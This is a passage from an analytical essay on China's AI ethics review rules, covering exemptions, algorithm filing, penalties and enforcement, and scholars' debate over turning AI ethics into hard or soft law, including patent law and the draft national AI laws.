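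The exemption matters most for the second entry on the list. Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) that recommendation services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation ability" must file their algorithms with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. Similar duties apply to deep synthesis and generative AI. This test requires only one of the two characteristics, while the reconsideration list requires both, so nearly every public service under the second entry should already have to file.

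Filing alone isn't enough, because ethics must also be a condition of approval or part of what the authorities supervise. It's unclear whether algorithm filing meets this requirement, because the Chinese text puts only a list comma between "condition of approval" (审批条件) and "content of supervision" (监管内容). CSET translates the same phrase in the draft with "and", while Geopolitechs uses "or" for the final text. If both are necessary, algorithm filing probably fails, since a filing isn't an approval. If one is enough, a company has a better argument that filing qualifies, because the rules on recommendation algorithms require providers to have an internal system for ethics review.

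Duan and colleagues give the example of a companion service that has completed its security assessment and algorithm filing. It can skip the second review if the filing process includes ethics as a condition, but they don't say that it does. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file, but no article of the 2026 AI Measures requires this. Even if the authorities do ask for proof, it could come from the company's own committee, in which case nobody outside the company would have judged the project's ethics.

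Timing is another reason to read the exemption narrowly. Providers of recommendation services file within ten working days after launch, whereas reconsideration happens before development starts. If filing were enough for an exemption, panels would see very few of the public services in the second entry, and the state would check the model only after the company had built it. A security assessment has the same weakness unless the authorities also use it to examine ethics. The Measures don't specify who decides whether the exemption applies, so the Hangzhou company would be wise to ask the provincial department before relying on it.

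The driverless taxi and the triage tool fall outside the three named areas, but Article 26 allows for others. Their developers would have to show, for example, that a road permit or a medical device approval already includes an ethics check.

### Penalties and enforcement

The violations in Article 47 of the 2023 Measures include going beyond what the committee approved and starting a listed project without passing both reviews. Article 48 covers committee members who neglect their duties, show favouritism or falsify material to help their organisation get approval. Anyone who causes damage can also face civil liability, and anyone who commits a crime can be prosecuted.

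Both articles leave administrative penalties to other texts, since a normative document can't create them. The Administrative Penalty Law provides for fines, loss of a licence, confiscation and, since its 2021 revision, limits on business activity, according to Guangdong's guide to the revision, *新行政处罚法理解与适用工作指引*.

Article 112 of the Law on Progress of Science and Technology provides the most direct basis for punishing violations of science and technology ethics in the research, development or use of technology. The employer or a government department can order the offender to correct the problem. If the project has public money or has produced illegal gains, the authorities can end it, recover the money and confiscate the gains. In serious cases, they can publicise the violation and bar the offender for a time from publicly funded research and from applying for related licences. The article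 also mentions administrative penalties "according to law" but doesn't set the amount of any fine.

Article 112 may not cover every breach of procedure. A company that skips reconsideration for a harmless project could argue that it broke the review rules but that its research wasn't unethical. The authorities could reply that review is itself an ethical requirement. The other three laws that the 2026 AI Measures cite don't completely fill this gap. The Personal Information Protection Law, for instance, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations, but only of its own rules on personal data.

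Researchers who obtain ethics approval by fraud commit misconduct under *科研失信行为调查处理规则* (2022), rules on research misconduct issued by 22 bodies. The science ministry also has a departmental rule on violations in research, *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (revised 2026). The revised version took effect on 20 March 2026 and covers companies as well as universities and institutes. Science departments and the bodies in charge of research programmes and platforms investigate violations, so the rule may matter most for publicly supported projects.

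The organisation is first responsible for investigating a violation. If the organisation or its head is the suspect, the department above it investigates instead. If there is no such department, as is usual for private companies, the provincial science authority organises the investigation. For publicly funded projects, the body that manages the funding organises it.

No penalty for skipping AI ethics review or reconsideration has turned up in the ministries' announcements or the law firms' notes. The 2026 AI Measures are new, and in late August 2026 the industry ministry was still organising city trials of them. Some cases may also never have become public, because organisations investigate their own staff first and neither set of Measures requires them to publish the result.

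## The scholars' debate on turning AI ethics into law

The legal scholars in this debate mostly agree that ethical norms do too little on their own, but they disagree about what the law should add. The main proposals are a procedure for ethical debate, legal force, better incentives, and rules that fit how engineers build AI.

### Zhao Peng and Xie Yaowen: the law should organise ethical debate

Zhao Peng and Xie Yaowen (2022) argue in *科技治理的伦理之维及其法治化路径* that technology governance, which used to focus on physical effects, now also has to deal with effects on values. They conclude that the law shouldn't treat technology as a neutral tool, because technology carries values of its own.

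Some scholars want the law to intervene, but only moderately. The law would set up permanent institutions for ethical deliberation, turn the results into several levels of conduct rules with some binding force, and let society regulate itself under state supervision.

Zhao Peng's *科技治理“伦理化”的法律意涵* helps explain the preference for procedure. People hold different ethical views, those views change, and nobody can be sure how a technology will affect society. The article therefore proposes broad principles and procedural duties "upstream", in research and design, and regulation "downstream" that responds to how people use the technology.

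China's current ethics review looks a lot like this, and a committee can follow the procedure without acting on the risks it identifies. For example, a company's committee could discuss whether a companion app will make lonely users dependent, record the concern and approve the app unchanged. The Measures set no threshold that a supervisor could cite to object, and one is hard to agree on because people's ethical views differ. The conduct rules could provide a threshold, but only if the deliberation produces rules more specific than "be fair".

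### Cai Lin: ethics needs legal force

Cai Lin (2024) argues in *算法科技伦理法制化的逻辑证成与建构进路* that the ethics of algorithms binds people too weakly. In Cai's view, the risks are severe and widespread, traditional computer ethics can't contain them, and existing written norms are flawed in both content and external force. Cai therefore proposes legal control, arguing that the norms have become specialised and systematic enough for it, and expects legislation to help innovation as well as contain risk.

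Peng Chengxin (2026) similarly holds in *论数字伦理的法律之治* that digital ethics needs legal guarantees to be put into practice, but adds that digital law loses its justification if it ignores basic ethics.

Adding a penalty to a vague rule doesn't make the rule clear. Suppose a law fined developers for "unfair" hiring software. "Fair" could mean that the software selects men and women at equal rates, or that it makes errors equally often for both. If the two groups of applicants differ, the software usually can't meet both standards. Until lawmakers choose one, developers can't know what the law punishes. Cai's plan may also include clearer norms, since Cai counts content among the flaws.

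Peng proposes that lawmakers write "doing good" (向善) into the purpose of the law, but developers' duty would be to disclose their algorithms and explain how these might affect people. This is more workable because a court can check whether a company explained its algorithm much more easily than whether the algorithm was good.

There is also a case for leaving some ethics outside the law. In *论数字伦理体系的建构*, Jiang Bixin and Liu Zhuoquan (2024) value digital ethics partly because it can overcome the limits of legal norms.

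Wang Shao's *人工智能伦理治理与人工智能法治的对齐* (2026) includes a thought experiment that shows how hard it can be to combine AI ethics governance and law. A friend puts a drunk man in the man's own highly automated car. The man gives it a few instructions and falls asleep, and the police stop the car on the way home. In one variation, the friend operates the system instead. Chinese law punishes drunk driving, but it's unclear whether either of them was the driver.

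Wang Shao thinks that neither law nor ethics can handle such cases alone. He wants the law to set a red line and ethics to provide a more flexible standard, with neither replacing the other. He adds that if the car's journey breached a minimum ethical standard of safety, the authorities could treat the people involved as drivers and apply traffic and criminal law to them. This is hard to accept, because people must be able to know in advance what criminal law punishes, and a flexible ethical standard doesn't make that clear.

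### Shen Kui: soft law can work better

Shen would keep AI ethics norms as soft law and look for ways to make people follow them. He distinguishes whether a norm deserves to be followed, which depends on how persuasive it is, from whether people follow it. In his view, AI ethics has an "effectiveness deficit" (实效赤字) because organisations put a lot of effort into writing norms, with little result.

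Part of his evidence is an inventory by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich. By April 2020 it contained more than 160 guidelines from around the world, including China's 2019 principles, and only 10 had a mechanism for putting them into practice. The count covers what the guidelines provide for, so it is weak evidence of how developers behave.

Shen also cites an experiment at North Carolina State University with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers told one group to use the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and didn't show the code to the other group. Everyone then answered eleven multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions in short scenarios. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' answers, among either students or professionals.

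This is decent evidence that a text alone doesn't change decisions. But the scenarios were hypothetical, the code covered computing in general, and no employer or review committee backed it. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the code had no effect.

Shen doesn't think the norms are useless either. He points to Google, which has reported every year on how it applies the AI principles it published in 2018, though he notes that no neutral party has fully assessed those reports. The example is weaker now, because in February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which shows how easily a company can rewrite its own soft law. A better example is the "datasheet", a standard form that describes where a training dataset came from and what it is suitable for. Microsoft, Google and IBM have all tried it internally.

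He gives seven causes of the deficit:

1. Nobody can force people to comply.
2. The norms are abstract and rarely go into technical detail.
3. There are too many overlapping norms, and they use the same words for different things.
4. Companies have little reason to comply voluntarily when speed brings profit.
5. Compliance can depend on earlier violations. For example, developers may need large amounts of data to build privacy tools, and someone may have collected that data by invading people's privacy.
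6. Business, industry and science each run on their own logic, so outside ethical pressure has limited influence.
7. People treat AI progress as inevitable and think society can only adapt.

Shen still sees five reasons to keep soft law. Organisations can write and update it quickly and adapt it to very different technologies. It leaves room for companies, governments and experts to cooperate and experiment. A widely shared norm also puts pressure on those who ignore it, and soft law can apply across borders, where a national law often can't.

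The table shows the six kinds of mechanism that he thinks could make soft law work.

| Mechanism | How it could work | An example or suggestion from Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Dedicated groups write, promote and monitor norms | The AI Now Institute's critical reports on the industry |
| Pressure | Press coverage, protest and monitoring make violations costly | The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won limits on the use of AI |
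| Incentives | Companies gain something by complying | Certification, government purchasing, research funding, lighter regulation |
| Technical methods | Developers get tools for handling ethics as they build | ECCOLA, a Finnish method for software teams |
| Benchmarks | Experts write specific standards for each use | Different concerns for robots that help people wash, walk or use the toilet |
| Links with hard law | Lawmakers adopt norms, or regulators use them to apply existing law | US regulators can treat a broken ethics promise as deceptive business conduct |

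For the last mechanism, Shen also writes that California has put the Asilomar AI Principles, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in 2017, into state legislation. He gives no source for this, and it's misleading. In 2018 California's legislature passed Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, which supports the principles but places no legal duty on anyone, so it is soft law like the principles themselves.

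Shen's biggest difficulty is that many of his mechanisms work through customers, employees and investors, while the harm often falls on other people. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm, for example, didn't buy the software and can't switch to a competitor. Shen admits that public pressure needs open debate, consumers who care, and real alternatives in the market. Links with hard law would help the applicant more, but he concedes that norms absorbed into hard law are no longer purely soft law.

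Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (2024), in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, also want soft and hard law to work together. They think hard law is too rigid to govern AI alone, and soft law lacks authority and supervision. They recommend improving how soft law is drafted and backing it with hard law. China has partly done this since 2023, because ethics committees must now check for fairness and controllability, which the 2021 Norms could only recommend.

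### Li Xueyao: the law should fit the technology

Li Xueyao (2024), in *人工智能伦理的法律性质*, asks how a legal system takes up ethical norms in the first place. He calls this juridification (法化) and wants it to produce compliance practices that people can carry out and predict. He finds three existing routes, each popular with a different school of ethics:

- **New rights.** Deontologists, who judge acts by duties and rights, tend to argue for new legal rights, such as rights that protect the person.
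- **Soft law.** Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, tend to prefer soft law and new regulatory tools.
- **Professional ethics.** Virtue ethicists, who focus on character, tend to rely on the ethics of a community or profession.

Under the first route, users of a companion app might gain a right to delete everything the app has learned about them. Under the second, a ministry could publish guidance on emotional dependence and test it with a few companies. Under the third, a professional association might discipline engineers who design an app to be addictive. These routes can be combined, and they are only loosely linked to ethical theories. A consequentialist, for example, could support an enforceable right if it had good results.

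Li then draws on the "nature of the thing" (事物本质), the idea that lawmakers can derive norms from the characteristics of what they regulate. He compares AI with biomedicine and finds three features that should shape how the law takes up AI ethics: developers can build moral rules into the technology itself, the right rule depends more on context, and procedures have to follow the technical process.

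One can object that facts about a technology don't show what people ought to do with it. Developers can program a chatbot to refuse certain questions, but they still have to decide which questions it should refuse. Lawmakers may also favour rules that are easy to program, such as a limit on daily use, over those that are harder to program, such as respect for a user's dignity. The three features are therefore more useful for designing a procedure than for choosing its values.

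### Does a review model from medicine suit AI?

Li's three features can be used to test how well a review model that began in medicine carries over to AI. The test below applies his comparison, but its conclusions aren't his.

A medical ethics committee mostly reads documents, but an AI ethics committee could also test the system, for instance by trying to get a chatbot to encourage self-harm. The 2026 AI Measures cover logs, explainability and resistance to interference, but a committee can still approve a project based on its application alone. Review normally happens before development, so there may be no system to test yet.

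The medical model of ethics review works badly for language models. A drug trial has a defined group of patients and a fixed treatment, whereas a language model might end up in a school, a bank or a hospital, and its developer can't describe every use in advance. A new review after a significant change in risk helps, but only if the committee learns of the change.

Developers collect data, train a model, test it, release it and keep updating it. Ethical problems can appear at any of these stages, so one decision at the start and a check every six or twelve months may miss many of them.

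The difference is one of degree, because drug trials also have phases and regulators monitor medicines after they go on sale. A study of AI that reads chest scans fits the medical approach fairly well, since it has patients, a clear purpose and a measurable result. A general-purpose AI model fits much less well, and reviewing it at several stages and testing the finished system would probably be more useful than a longer application form.

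### Patent law already contains ethical rules

Ethics already has legal effect in some areas. Liu Xin (2025), in *人工智能时代科技伦理的专利法回应*, uses the example of patent law, which has three kinds of ethical rule:

- Article 5 of China's Patent Law denies patents to inventions that violate social morality or harm the public interest.
- An invention must be useful, and this test includes whether it would harm society.
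- The law excludes some subjects altogether, including scientific discoveries, rules for mental activities, and methods of diagnosing or treating disease.

In patent law, an ethical judgement has a definite legal result, because an applicant whose invention fails the ethical check doesn't get the patent. Liu Xin nevertheless thinks the rules work poorly, because "social morality" is too vague to give examiners a usable standard. Ordinary industrial inventions rarely raised serious ethical problems, so the check became a formality with no dedicated body or staff. Commercial interests have also pushed patent offices to allow patents on more and more subjects.

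Patent offices used to treat algorithms as abstract ideas, but they now allow patents on many of their technical applications. Liu Xin worries about patents on basic methods that a whole industry needs, such as Google's US patent on dropout, a common technique for training neural networks. One remedy would be to require owners to license such patents on fair and equal terms.

To make Article 5 more concrete, Liu Xin would sort violations under four principles also used in medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just. For example, inventions that endanger health would fall under avoiding harm, and ones that stop people from sharing fairly in the results of science would fall under justice. Patent offices would also need dedicated staff for ethical review.

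Liu Xin's proposal to read "inventor" more broadly is weaker. Most countries refuse to accept an AI system as an inventor, and the proposal is based on a 2021 Australian judgment that an appeal court overturned in 2022. The article doesn't mention the reversal.

The patent example supports Cai's critics more than Cai. The ethical rules in patent law have had full legal force for decades, but by Liu Xin's account they still do little, because they are vague and nobody has the job of applying them. Patent law is also a limited tool for controlling technology, because a company that is refused a patent doesn't get a monopoly but can still build and sell the product.

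### Ethics in the draft AI laws and the Cybersecurity Law

Two groups of scholars have each drafted an AI law for China, though neither draft has legal force. Some of the drafters explain their proposals in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a collection of short essays by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues.

The Scholars' Draft comes from seven universities, including China University of Political Science and Law. Zhang Linghan writes that it puts the principle of ethics review ahead of its other basic principles. The Model Law 2.0, from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes ethics review a general duty of AI developers and providers. A national AI authority would also set up an expert committee to study ethical problems and guide reviews. Either draft would move AI ethics review from a normative document into a law, which can create fines.

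The first proposal has a gap. Zhang Linghan wants to exempt scientific research and free open-source AI from the law so that it doesn't hold back innovation. But much of what ethics committees review is research. With a broad exemption, the law could put ethics review first and then leave many of the reviewed projects to the existing Measures.

Cheng Ying, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, reports in the same collection that companies struggle to tell ethics review apart from the assessment of large models, and that the two partly overlap. Cheng wants a single system for both. In another of the essays, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue place ethics review under a principle of safety and reliability. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao Jingwu's later theory that a review of reasonableness is separate from a judgement on safety.

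*论人工智能立法的基本路径* (2024) suggests that an AI law should treat research and use differently. For research, the law would respect scientists' autonomy and build ethics into development. For use, it would rely on new rights and on regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision. This approach would combine two of Li's routes.

The Cybersecurity Law has mentioned AI ethics since its latest amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translates a newspaper article by the law scholar Zou Xuegeng that quotes the new Article 20. In the first paragraph of Article 20, the state undertakes to improve "ethical norms for artificial intelligence" and to support research, computing power and risk monitoring. The paragraph doesn't mention ethics review. Ministries can cite it when they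 write ethics rules, but it gives companies no duties that ministries could enforce.

The State Council's 2023 legislative plan included preparations to submit a draft national AI law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. In June 2026, Sun Xiaoxia's *中國人工智能立法* still described drafting as something China would push forward. Wang Yi's *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) calls for a dedicated law because the current rules are scattered across many texts, leaving gaps and duplication.

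Sun argues that regulators should ask whether a system's ability to act and its ability to judge both match the task, and opposes building the law around a list of risks. In Sun's view, human judgement should come before efficiency in courts and schools, while efficiency can come first in media and industry as long as companies respect copyright, truthfulness and workers' rights. The reconsideration list, by contrast, sorts projects mainly by type and effect. Sun's approach would be difficult to apply because regulators can't directly observe how well a system judges. Sun therefore proposes relying on things they can check, such as whether the system can explain its results and whether outsiders can audit it.
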